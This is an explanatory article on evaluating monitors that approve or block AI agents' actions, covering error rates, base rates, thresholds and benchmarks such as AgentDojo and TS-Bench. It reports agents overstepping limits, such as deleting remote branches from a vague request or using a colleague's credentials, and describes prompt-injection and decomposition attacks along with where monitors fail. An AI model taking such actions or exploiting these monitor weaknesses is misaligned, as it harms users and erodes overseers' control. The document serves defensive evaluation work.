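# How to evaluate monitors of AI agent actions so that test scores predict deployment performance

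## What an action monitor does and what its test score should predict

An action monitor is a program that reads an action an AI agent is about to take or has just taken, and allows it, blocks it or flags it for a person to look at. Many monitors are language models, and their makers also call them guards, guardrails or permission classifiers. Monitors became necessary when developers let language models run commands, send email and move money. A person who must approve every such action tends to stop reading the requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

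Developers compare monitors by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with known answers. A score is useful to the extent that it predicts how well the monitor will perform in deployment. Benchmark scores often predict this poorly, and computer security researchers had already identified most of the reasons in their work on malware and intrusion detectors.

An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a mailbox search, a shell command or a bank transfer. The model writes a tool call, which names the tool and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software executes the call and returns the result as text, then the model reads the result and writes the next call, until the task is finished. A step is one action together with its context, and a trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one run.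 A single step can be harmful, and so can a trajectory whose steps may each be harmless on their own. For example, an agent can leak customer records by copying them into a shared folder and making that folder public an hour later.

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, write the monitor's job at step $t$ as a function:

$$y_t = f(a_t, H_t, u, T)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action that the agent proposes, $H_t$ is the history of earlier actions and their results, $u$ is the user's request, and $T$ is the set of descriptions of the available tools. The output $y_t$ is a safety label. Some monitors receive only part of the history. Some return only a yes or no, while TS-Guard, the monitor that Mou and colleagues built, returns a short analysis, judgments on whether the request was harmful and whether the action stems from an attack, and a three-level safety rating.

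### From a request to a verdict

In one incident described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user told the agent to "clean up old branches." A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Some branches exist only on the developer's own machine, while remote branches are stored on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match the ones to remove, and issued a command to delete them.

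Auto mode is the monitor Anthropic built to catch actions like this one. By November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the fixed order of checks for each tool call. The user's own rules come first, and a rule that allows or denies the command normally decides the outcome. Auto mode then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory, with few exceptions. Deleting remote branches is neither, so unless the user has written a rule for it, the call goes to the classifier, a second language model.

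The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from read-only lookups) and the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes the results of the tool calls because they could contain hostile text. The classifier is instructed to err toward blocking when it gives its first answer, which is a single word. If that answer is to block, it examines the same input again and reasons before it decides.

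In the branch example, the monitor blocks the command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. The agent receives the refusal and can look for a safer route or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. The same command would have been fine if the user had named those branches, so no one could label this step correctly from the command alone.

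Auto mode makes this check before the action runs, so it can still prevent harm, but the check delays the action. A monitor that reviews afterwards can run for longer and read a whole trajectory, but it can only report what has happened. Claude Code also has a check of this kind. When a subagent (a helper to which the main agent delegates part of the work) finishes, the classifier reads its full action history and attaches a warning if something looks wrong. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents also works after the fact. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months and raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests by staff. The outlet also reported that lower latency could eventually allow checks before actions.

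Monitors also differ in how developers make them. Auto mode's classifier is a general-purpose model that works from a long written prompt, and Anthropic can change its behaviour by editing the prompt. TS-Guard is a trained classifier. Its developers took a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and adjusted its weights by reinforcement learning on labelled steps. *StepGuard* (2026) describes another trained guard that also runs just before a tool does. This difference matters for testing because a trained monitor has a training set that evaluators can compare with the test set. A prompted monitor has no such set, but developers who rewrite its prompt after each error they see are still fitting it to those cases.

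### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Each monitor decision falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented, but they give error rates close to those Anthropic published for auto mode.

| | Monitor blocks or flags | Monitor allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe steps | 83 (caught) | 17 (missed) | 100 |
| Safe steps | 40 (false positives) | 9,860 (correctly allowed) | 9,900 |

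The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor lets through, here 17 of 100, or 17%. Recall is one minus the miss rate, or 83%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that the monitor blocks or flags, here 40 of 9,900, or 0.4%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are unsafe, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. If the base rate changes while both error rates stay the same, the share of blocks that were justified (83 of 123 in the table) also changes.

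Many monitors score each action and block those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but raises more false alarms. A miss rate means little on its own, because a monitor that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero.

The threshold can determine which of two monitors is better. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares a trained classifier, RoBERTa-large, with the general model Claude Haiku, prompted with a few examples, on a task closely related to action monitoring, which is deciding what permissions an agent needs. RoBERTa-large withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, compared with 11% for Haiku. The paper also measures the risk from granting unnecessary permissions, across a range of settings. Wherever Haiku was set to let fewer than 84% of tasks through automatically, some setting of RoBERTa-large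 let at least as many through with less of this risk. Only Haiku could let more than 84% through. A team could therefore reasonably choose Haiku to minimize interruptions or RoBERTa-large to minimize risk.

### The target quantity

Since so much depends on such choices, a developer should write down what a test is meant to predict before running it. The target quantity is the deployment figure that the test should forecast, stated with its population, unit, threshold and period. An example: among all steps that coding agents take at one company over the next three months, the share of unsafe steps that the monitor will let through, at a threshold that blocks 0.5% of safe ones. In symbols, with $s(x)$ for the monitor's score on step $x$, $\tau$ for the threshold and $D$ for the stream of steps in those three months, the target is

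$$M = P_D\big(s(x) \le \tau \mid x \text{ unsafe}\big), \quad \text{where } P_D\big(s(x) > \tau \mid x \text{ safe}\big) = 0.005.$$

A test computes the same fraction on a test set. The result can differ from $M$ because the test set is small or because its cases are unlike the steps in $D$. Adding more cases of the same kind reduces only the error due to small sample size. A mismatch between the test cases and $D$ also affects the threshold. If developers pick $\tau$ to block 0.5% of the safe steps in the test set, and the company's ordinary work looks different, the monitor may block 2% of safe steps in deployment. The test's miss rate would then have been measured at a different false-alarm rate from the one in deployment.

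Reported miss rates for Anthropic's auto mode range from 7% to 17%, measured on different versions of the monitor and different sets of unsafe actions. Anthropic measured 17% on dangerous actions from real sessions, which employees had refused or later review had flagged. In August 2026, it reported that auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers. The same article gives 7% for synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, had inserted into real coding trajectories, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks were built to find the classifier's weak points. Even so, the highest of the three rates comes from the real sessions, so it is hard to guess in advance whether a test will overstate or understate the miss rate in deployment.

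A buyer choosing between two monitors does not need to know $M$, as long as the monitor with the better test score also performs better in deployment. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a position paper on agent evaluation, uses this criterion and says a benchmark has predictive validity if its rankings forecast the rankings on cases outside it. The paper explains how to test the idea but leaves much of the testing to others. A correct ranking would not help someone decide whether an agent may run unattended on a production database, because that decision requires the value of $M$.

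### Three benchmarks: AgentDojo, AgentHarm and TS-Bench

AgentDojo is about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) with 74 tools. They wrote 97 ordinary user tasks, for instance to pay a bill, and 27 injection tasks, for instance to send as much money as possible to the attacker. Within each environment they paired every user task with every injection task:

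$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

The 629 security cases therefore combine a much smaller number of user and attacker tasks. The collection has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). After each run, fixed code inspects the state of the environment to determine whether the user's task and the attacker's task each succeeded.

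*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) covers malicious requests from users. It contains 110 harmful tasks written by hand, ten in each of eleven categories such as fraud, harassment and terrorism. Each task has a detailed and an open-ended wording, and each wording appears with and without a hint about which tool to call first, which makes 440 variants. The 104 tools are harmless imitations of services such as web search and email. Every harmful task has a benign counterpart on the same topic. For example, ordering a forged passport is paired with reporting a lost one to the consular office. Of the 440 variants, 44 are for tuning and 264 for public testing, and the team keeps the other 132 private.

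Both collections grade agents, but they can be turned into tests of a monitor in two ways. One is to place the monitor in the loop and see what changes. *StepGuard* does this with AgentDojo, measuring attack success and task completion with its guard in front of each tool. The other is to record agents at work and label each step. Mou and colleagues made TS-Bench this way, labelling steps as safe, controversial or unsafe in trajectories from agents running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B. The tasks came from AgentHarm, AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and AgentAlign.

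The TS-Bench test set has 7,188 steps, with 5,237 from Agent Security Bench, 1,220 from AgentDojo and 731 from AgentHarm. The training set has 2,193 steps, drawn from AgentAlign and from three Agent Security Bench domains that the test set leaves out. In the test set, 1,633 steps are labeled unsafe and 1,781 controversial. The base rate of unsafe steps is 23%, or 47% if controversial steps count as unsafe. Either figure is almost certainly far above the rate in ordinary office work.

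Researchers can partly measure how much such collections leave out. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, condensed the cases in three agent-safety benchmarks, including AgentHarm, into short rules and added those rules to an agent's instructions. They then had a language model generate new tasks for the same environments and tools. The agent still acted unsafely in more than 20% of the new tasks. Because the tasks were generated to elicit unsafe behaviour, this figure doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave in practice, but it does mean that a benchmark can miss a substantial part of the unsafe behaviour possible with its own tools.

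### Ten pitfalls from computer security

Security researchers trained classifiers to spot malicious programs and network traffic long before there were AI agents to monitor, and good laboratory scores often misled them. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) sorts the causes into ten pitfalls. The team assigned two reviewers to each of 30 papers from the four leading security conferences and found at least three pitfalls in every paper. Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least in part, data snooping affected 73%, and the rarest pitfall affected 17%. The papers discussed only 22% of the instances the reviewers found. The team also surveyed the researchers who wrote the papers, and all 49 who replied accepted that at least one pitfall might affect their own work.

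Taking harmless and malicious examples from different sources can distort a test score considerably. One Android malware detector caught 96% of malicious apps when the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese markets, but 85% when both came from Google's store.

The ten pitfalls carry over to action monitors as follows.

| Pitfall | Form it takes for an action monitor |
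|---|---|
| Sampling bias | Test steps come from simulated banks and inboxes; the monitor will guard a real company's servers. |
| Label inaccuracy | Annotators, or a labelling model, guess what the user had authorised. |
| Data snooping | Developers see test scenarios, or near copies of them, before the final test. |
| Spurious correlations | All attacks share a phrase or an address, and the monitor learns to spot that. |
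| Biased parameter selection | Developers tune the threshold or the prompt on the cases whose results they report. |
| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody tries a plain rule, such as blocking every remote deletion. |
| Inappropriate performance measures | Accuracy looks excellent when unsafe steps are rare, even for a monitor that allows everything. |
| Base rate fallacy | A low false-positive rate hides the fact that most alarms on live traffic are false. |
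| Lab-only evaluation | The monitor grades recorded steps and never faces an agent that reacts to a block. |
| Inappropriate threat model | A fixed list of attacks stands in for people who rewrite an attack after it fails. |

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that the builders of enforcement systems for agents have each introduced their own benchmark along with the system, which makes it hard to tell what any system adds. A shared baseline is an easy fix. The paper uses one that is close to the simplest check computable from a record of a run, comparing whether the agent should have written anything with whether it did. A monitor that cannot match this baseline does not justify its running costs.

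*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up co-written by Arp, lists nine further pitfalls specific to language models. It reports at least one in each of 72 papers from 2023 and 2024, and those papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. Two of the nine apply directly to monitors that are language models. One is that a trajectory may be too long for the model to read in full, so the model may miss the step that reveals the problem. The other is that one product name may cover several models. Auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published the 17% miss rate. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic can substitute another model from its own servers. A forecast for "auto mode" over the next three months therefore has to name the model or allow for a change of model during that time.

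## Base rates, thresholds and the unit that is counted

Precision, the share of a monitor's blocks that are justified, depends on the base rate as well as the monitor's error rates. Auto mode's published miss rate is 17% and its false-positive rate is 0.4%. A monitor with exactly these error rates can have a precision of 99% on one stream of actions and 2% on another.

### Precision

Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $m$ for the miss rate and $f$ for the false-positive rate. Among $N$ actions, $N\pi$ are unsafe, and the monitor catches $N\pi(1-m)$ of them. The other $N(1-\pi)$ are safe, and it wrongly blocks $N(1-\pi)f$ of those. Precision is the number of justified blocks divided by the number of all blocks, and $N$ cancels:

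$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

The table below works this out for one million actions, using Anthropic's own error rates. According to a web summary by gu-log (2026), those rates come from 52 real unsafe actions and 10,000 tool calls.

| Unsafe share of actions | Unsafe actions caught | Safe actions blocked | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 249,000 | 2,800 | 99% | .90 | 94.6% |
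| 1% | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% | .75 | 99.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% | .28 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% | .04 | 99.6% |

Once unsafe actions are rare, the number of wrongly blocked actions stays close to 4,000, because nearly all of the million actions are safe. Only the number of justified blocks keeps shrinking. Rewriting the formula as odds separates the part that belongs to the traffic from the part that belongs to the monitor:

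$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-m}{f}$$

For this monitor, the last fraction is about 208, so half of its blocks are justified when about one action in 209 is unsafe. If only one in 10,000 is unsafe, reaching the same precision would require cutting the false-positive rate from 0.4% to about 0.008%, a 48-fold reduction. Catching every unsafe action without changing the false-positive rate would only raise precision from 2.0% to 2.4%.

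Whether 2% is tolerable depends on what happens after a block. In auto mode, the agent can look for another route, so 4,000 wrong blocks per million actions (one in 250) may be tolerable. A security team that reads every alarm by hand would face about 48 false alarms for each real one and would probably stop reading carefully.

The calculation assumes that $m$ and $f$ stay the same when the base rate changes. This is true if only the proportion of unsafe cases changes. But a new deployment usually also brings different kinds of safe work and unsafe action, so the table covers only one source of error in a forecast.

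*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that a high share of alarms were for safe trajectories in four pairings of a research dataset with a monitor. If the monitors' error rates stayed the same, that share would be higher in traffic where unsafe trajectories are rarer.

### F1, accuracy and the ROC curve

Papers on monitors often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In terms of counts it is

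$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of unsafe cases caught, $FP$ the number of safe cases blocked and $FN$ the number of unsafe cases missed. Precision varies with the base rate, so F1 does as well. In the table it falls from .90 to .04 without any change in the monitor. Nobody can convert a published F1 to another base rate without knowing the two error rates behind it.

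Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, instead rises as unsafe actions become rarer, but it is no more useful. At one unsafe action in 1,000, a monitor that allows everything is 99.9% accurate, higher than the 99.6% in the table.

A high base rate causes the opposite problem, because it makes a monitor that blocks everything look good. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, came across a clear case while auditing benchmarks for cues that give away the label. The AgentHarm part of TS-Bench has 731 steps, of which 525 are unsafe if controversial steps count as unsafe. Calling every step unsafe catches all 525 and wrongly blocks the other 206, so

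$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 525}{2 \times 525 + 206} = .836.$$

TS-Guard scores .902 on the same steps, but a monitor that cannot tell the two kinds of step apart comes within seven points of that. A reader would not guess this from the .902 alone.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of safe cases that the monitor allows, so blocking everything scores only $(1+0)/2 = .500$, the same as tossing a coin. TS-Guard scores .754. Balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate, so the monitor in the first table scores .913 in every row, even when its precision falls to 2%.

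The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve also ignores the base rate. It plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, and neither quantity depends on how common unsafe cases are. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Arp and colleagues illustrate the problem with artificial data containing one attack per hundred harmless cases. Their detector catches 99% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and its ROC curve looks excellent, yet it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks caught. With one attack per 10,000 harmless cases, the same point on the curve would mean 10,000 false alarms for every 99 attacks caught.

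If a deployer can accept a false-positive rate of at most 0.5%, only the leftmost 0.5% of the ROC plot is usable. The AUC averages recall over all false-positive rates, most of which no deployer would accept. Two monitors with equal AUC can therefore differ greatly in recall within the usable range.

Arp and colleagues recommend computing the area under the ROC curve only up to a tolerable false-positive rate and showing a precision-recall curve alongside it. They also warn that precision is misleading if the test set has too many attacks, and suggest using the Matthews correlation coefficient in that case, which is computed from true and false positives and true and false negatives. But that coefficient also depends on the base rate. For the monitor above, it is .87 when 30% of actions are unsafe and .38 when one in 1,000 is. It is safer to publish the miss rate and the false-positive rate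 at a stated threshold, and to let each deployer compute precision for the base rates that seem plausible in their deployment.

### Steps, interactions and sessions

Every error rate is a fraction of the units counted, and for an agent the unit can be a step, an interaction (all the steps recorded for one task), a trajectory or a user's whole session. The choice of unit can affect the score as much as the choice of monitor.

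For example, Demirkiran and Ernstberger recomputed TS-Guard's result on the AgentHarm steps so that each of the 197 interactions had equal weight, however many steps it contained. F1 dropped from .902 to .719, while balanced accuracy rose from .754 to .776. The remaining figures in the table follow from their published accuracy, F1 and balanced accuracy.

| | Each step counts equally | Each interaction counts equally |
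|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 72% | 37% |
| Recall | 97% | 97% |
| Share of safe cases allowed | 54% | 58% |
| Precision | 84% | 57% |
| F1 | .902 | .719 |
| Balanced accuracy | .754 | .776 |
| F1 of calling everything unsafe | .836 | .535 |

Harmful interactions in this dataset average 7.29 steps and benign ones 1.65. Counting by step therefore gives the average harmful interaction more than four times the weight of the average benign one, and makes a collection with 72 harmful and 125 benign interactions look mostly harmful. Weighting each interaction equally halves the base rate, which alone would lower F1 to about .70. Recall barely changes, but balanced accuracy rises because the monitor does slightly better on safe cases. Its wrong blocks fell more often in the longer benign interactions, which now count for less.

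TS-Guard's lead over a monitor that blocks everything is .18 at the lower F1 and only .07 at the higher one, .902. In the test that produced the .902, TS-Guard caught 509 of 525 unsafe steps but also blocked 95 of 206 safe ones. That false-positive rate of 46% would make an agent unusable if ordinary work were at all like AgentHarm's benign tasks.

Whether to count steps or tasks depends on what the developer wants to know. To estimate how often the agent will be interrupted per thousand tool calls, the developer should count steps. To estimate how many tasks will go wrong, the developer should count tasks and also check whether the monitor caught the step that mattered. A monitor that catches six of the seven unsafe steps in an interaction may have prevented the harm by catching the first one, or it may have missed the step that transferred the money.

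The unit also matters for the false-positive rate. Demirkiran and Ernstberger looked at recordings from LinuxArena, a benchmark in which agents work in live software environments, with scores from a monitor that runs on Claude Opus 4.6. The monitor detected 43% of attacks when the threshold was set to flag 1% of honest trajectories, and about 79% when it was set to flag 1% of honest steps, on a set with four more attacks. The second threshold is far more lenient because the 200 honest trajectories contain 12,494 steps, or about 62 each. Flagging 1% of steps therefore means some 125 false alarms, while flagging 1% of trajectories means two flagged trajectories.

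### How false alarms add up over a session

If the monitor wrongly flags each safe step with probability $f$, and each flag is independent of the others, then a safe session of $n$ steps gets through without a false alarm with probability $(1-f)^n$. The chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If a monitor wrongly flags $f = 0.4\%$ of harmless actions, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 4% in a session of ten actions, 33% in one of a hundred and 55% in one of two hundred. Keeping that chance to 5% over two hundred actions would require a rate of about 0.026% per action. A benchmark of short tasks will therefore understate how often people with long sessions see a false alarm, even if its rate per action is correct.

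*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk as the probability that a monitor raises an alarm at any point in a safe sequence. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that one user task can involve several agent runs, and that a reviewer has to deal with the whole task. If a system tries a task three times, a false alarm in any run can send the task to the reviewer, so each retry adds another chance of a false alarm.

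When flags cluster within episodes, assuming they are independent overestimates the share of episodes with at least one flag. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector for the moment when an agent gives in and leaks information. At a nominal flag rate of 5% per call, about 69% of episodes would have at least one flag if flags were independent. Only 59% did, because an episode with one flag was likely to have more.

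Clustering of this kind lowers the share of sessions that contain a false alarm but concentrates the false alarms on fewer users. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of actions in the work of 90% of users and 3.1% in the work of the other 10%, perhaps system administrators. The average is still 0.4% of actions, but 18% of 100-action sessions now contain a false alarm, instead of the 33% that the formula gives. Among the administrators, the figure is 96%. The average rate per action doesn't show these differences. A developer who plans to halt the agent at the first flag should measure the rate per session, separately for groups whose work differs.

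### Setting the threshold on safe traffic

A developer can set a threshold without any unsafe cases. The developer collects safe sessions from the intended deployment, runs the monitor over them without letting it block anything, and records the highest score in each session. A session triggers an alarm when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so a threshold above 99.5% of these highest scores will flag about 0.5% of safe sessions. The developer then freezes the threshold before running the monitor on the test set to find the miss rate.

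A monitor's false positive rate does not depend on the base rate, and the safe sessions needed to measure it are easy to find because almost all traffic is safe. Unlabelled traffic is often good enough. For example, if one session in 10,000 is secretly unsafe and the target is to flag 0.5% of sessions, at most one in 50 flagged sessions will be unsafe.

A small sample can still give a threshold that is too low by luck. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, correct for this with a margin based on the binomial distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their threshold flags no more than a share $\alpha$ of the good trajectories, as long as future ones come from the same distribution as the sample. The guarantee needs a minimum number of good trajectories:

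$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Setting a threshold that flags at most 5% of safe sessions, with 95% confidence, requires a sample of at least 59 safe sessions. Lowering that limit to 0.5% requires at least 598. At these minimum sizes, the threshold equals the highest score in the sample, so one session with an unusually high score can make the monitor much less sensitive. A larger sample is therefore worth having.

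Sadhuka and colleagues developed the method for verifiers, which are models that score whether an agent is on course for a correct answer. For a verifier, a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, they aimed for a false-alarm rate of at most 40%. Stopping a run whenever the verifier's estimated chance of success fell below 40% gave false alarms on 60% of the good runs, because each extra step gave the score another chance to dip. A threshold set on each run's most suspicious score reduced this to 12%, but caught only 36% of the failing runs. The full method first combines the scores so far into one measure of the evidence that a run is failing. It had a false-alarm rate of 31% and caught 78% of the failing runs. A correct threshold controls false alarms, but what the monitor can catch at that threshold depends largely on how it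 combines its scores over a session.

Choosing the threshold on the test set produces scores that a deployer cannot reproduce. The developer has used labels for unsafe actions to pick the value that suits those cases, and nobody has such labels in advance for live traffic. Arp and colleagues note that even a reasonable-looking point on a test-set ROC curve can be hard to reproduce in practice, because real network traffic is so varied.

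Choosing a monitor by F1 also makes the choice depend on the test set's base rate. According to gu-log, auto mode's quick first check misses 6.6% of unsafe actions and wrongly stops 8.5% of safe ones. Adding the slower second check changes these rates to 17% and 0.4%. On a test set that was half unsafe, the first check alone would have the better F1, .93 against .91, so a developer who chose by F1 would drop the second check. If one action in 1,000 were unsafe, dropping it would catch 104 more unsafe actions per million actions but wrongly block about 81,000 more safe ones.

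### When the alarm comes

The measures described so far count a flag anywhere in a harmful trajectory as a detection. But a flag raised after the agent has emailed a customer database to a stranger is too late to prevent the leak. Flagging at the first harmless message would stop a lot of ordinary work if the monitor did the same for every user. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore marks a harm window in each harmful trajectory and checks whether the monitor's first flag falls inside it.

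The window opens at $E$, the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful, and closes at $O_{\text{exec}}$, the tool call with which the agent starts to carry out the attacker's overall goal. In one example, a user leads an agent through a phishing scheme one small request at a time. At message 14 the agent drafts an email that asks employees for their passwords. At message 25 it commits to sending the email, and the window opens. It later collects the passwords and logs in to the company's portal, and at message 68 it makes the call that mails the stolen financial data to the attacker. A first flag at message 14 is early, one at message 71 is late, and one anywhere from message 25 to message 68 counts.

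Let $t^*$ be the position of the first message whose score reaches the threshold $\theta$, with $t^* = \infty$ if none does, and let $W = [E, O_{\text{exec}}]$. The aim is to choose the monitor $M$ and the threshold so as to solve

$$\max_{M,\theta}\; P(t^* \in W \mid \text{harmful}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(t^* < \infty \mid \text{benign}) \le \alpha.$$

Pramod and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 10%. They divide recall into three shares, according to whether the first flag is early, timely or late, and count only the timely share. They leave out F1 because it depends on the benchmark's base rate, which is arbitrary. Neither probability in their objective depends on that rate.

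The benchmark has about 6,200 conversations and covers two kinds of attack, decomposition and prompt injection. In a decomposition attack, like the phishing scheme, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. The prompt injection conversations are built on recorded AgentDojo runs. A language model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's replies and simulated the tools. The table gives the results on decomposition attacks for four monitors, which also run on Gemma 4. The last two columns give the share of harmful trajectories in which the first flag fell inside the window.

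| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Recall | In window, threshold picked on test cases | In window, threshold fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, on its own | .90 | .78 | .33 | .33 |
| The whole conversation, for the intent of the tasks | .96 | .96 | .17 | .04 |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | .95 | .94 | .43 | .26 |
| Suspicious quotes that a model has extracted | .95 | .93 | .50 | .36 |

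The monitor with the highest AUC and recall is the worst at locating the harm. Even the best of the four puts its first flag inside the window in only half of the trajectories, and that is with a threshold picked on the test cases. The last column instead sets the threshold on a small calibration set of benign conversations and averages the results over 500 random draws of that set. This hardly changes recall, but it changes the order of the monitors, and the one that reads a single message overtakes the one that reads everything and judges the latest action. A stricter threshold can turn an early flag into a timely one, so picking the threshold on the test cases can raise the timing score a lot.

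Almost all of the lost credit comes from early flags, which are a less serious fault than the score suggests. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of them. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as drafting the phishing email or looking up a target's details. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and only one had no good reason. Many security teams would want to know about a phishing email while it was being drafted. The placement of $E$ is also uncertain, because a language model chose it and a second model chose the same message in only 27 of 40 conversations. The timing score is therefore best treated as a lower bound on useful detection. It still distinguishes monitors with nearly equal AUC, and a deployer whose monitor stops the agent at the first flag needs to know how much innocent-looking work comes before that flag.

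Timing was much easier on prompt injection, where the window is typically two messages long. The monitor that judges the latest action raised its first flag within that window in 95% of cases. The monitor that judges the intent of the tasks had an AUC of .52, barely better than chance. Every injection conversation in the benchmark contains the hidden instruction, including the benign ones in which the agent ignores it, and this monitor gave its maximum score to 63% of the benign ones. No threshold can separate cases that share the top score, so its false-positive rate could not go below 63% unless it flagged nothing. Coarse scores are a problem for better monitors too. With a false-positive limit of 2% instead of 10%, five of the six combinations of the three main monitors and two attack types had no usable threshold.

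The benchmark also includes conversations in which the user makes the same harmful requests but the agent refuses at the point where the harm would have begun. Nothing harmful happens, so Pramod and colleagues count any flag as a false positive. At thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary benign conversations, monitors that judge actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these refusals on most of the models tested. Some deployers would want those alarms because the user asked for something harmful. Those who don't need to include refused requests in the safe traffic they use to set the threshold.

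## Where test cases and their labels come from

A monitor's miss rate and false-positive rate are averages over the cases in a test. If the test has a different mix of cases from the deployment, the averages will usually differ too. This is sampling bias. Suppose that unsafe actions come in several kinds. Kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the unsafe actions in deployment, the monitor misses a share $m_k$ of them, and each has a chance $q_k$ of ending up in the test. The test's miss rate will then be about

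$$m_{\text{test}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k q_k m_k}{\sum_k w_k q_k}$$

If every kind is equally likely to enter the test, this equals the deployment miss rate, $\sum_k w_k m_k$. Drawing unsafe actions at random from live traffic would achieve this, but unsafe actions are too rare for that to be practical.

### How developers obtain unsafe cases

Capable agents seldom misbehave on their own, and sometimes they don't misbehave even when a researcher tempts them. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) describes 288 runs of Claude Code on tasks that included attacks written for the experiment. The agent finished every task and never proposed an unauthorised action, so the runs could not show whether the safeguard under test worked.

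Developers write unsafe cases by hand, generate them with a language model, insert them into real sessions or provoke an agent into producing them. Invented cases, whether written by people or models, tend to cover familiar failures. Inserting a failure into a real session at least keeps the rest of it realistic. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), a model edited real coding sessions to add failures such as a leaked password or an unrequested deletion, and a filter removed implausible results. But the mix of failures among the 2,904 trajectories reflects the researchers' choices. Only 45 had the highest severity, because catastrophes are hard to insert plausibly.

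Provoked cases are useful because the agent really chose the action. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a second model continue each one by playing both the user and the tools. The second model steered the session toward one of three situations. In one, the server rejects the agent's credentials while a colleague's working credentials sit in a nearby file. In another, the file the agent needs to edit is write-protected. In the third, the user only asks questions, so any change the agent makes is overeager. With three agents, this gave 900 runs.

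A judge model rated the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals, and clearly more realistic than scenarios built from scratch. The share of runs with the overeager behaviour ranged from 1% to 94%, depending mostly on the situation. In the credentials scenario, it was only 1% to 6%. If a developer pools such runs into a test set, the mix of behaviour will therefore depend on which situations the developer thought of, even if each run looks real.

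Safe cases are easy to collect but often too easy to judge. Agents mostly read files, run tests and edit code, and almost any monitor will allow these actions. The difficult safe cases are actions that look dangerous but that the user requested, such as dropping a database table, and these are rare in a random sample. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) instead pairs each misbehaviour with a harmless counterpart, with 3,010 samples in total. Such a test better shows whether a monitor can tell the two apart, but it will probably overstate how often the monitor interrupts ordinary work. To measure that, a developer also needs a sample of real traffic.

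### What coverage audits find missing

A coverage audit looks for unsafe behaviour that a benchmark could have included but did not. Chen and colleagues audited three agent-safety benchmarks by having a model list realistic sequences of tool calls, work out where each could go wrong, and write new tasks around those points. They counted a new task as not covered by the benchmark if the agent still acted unsafely with the benchmark's rules in its instructions.

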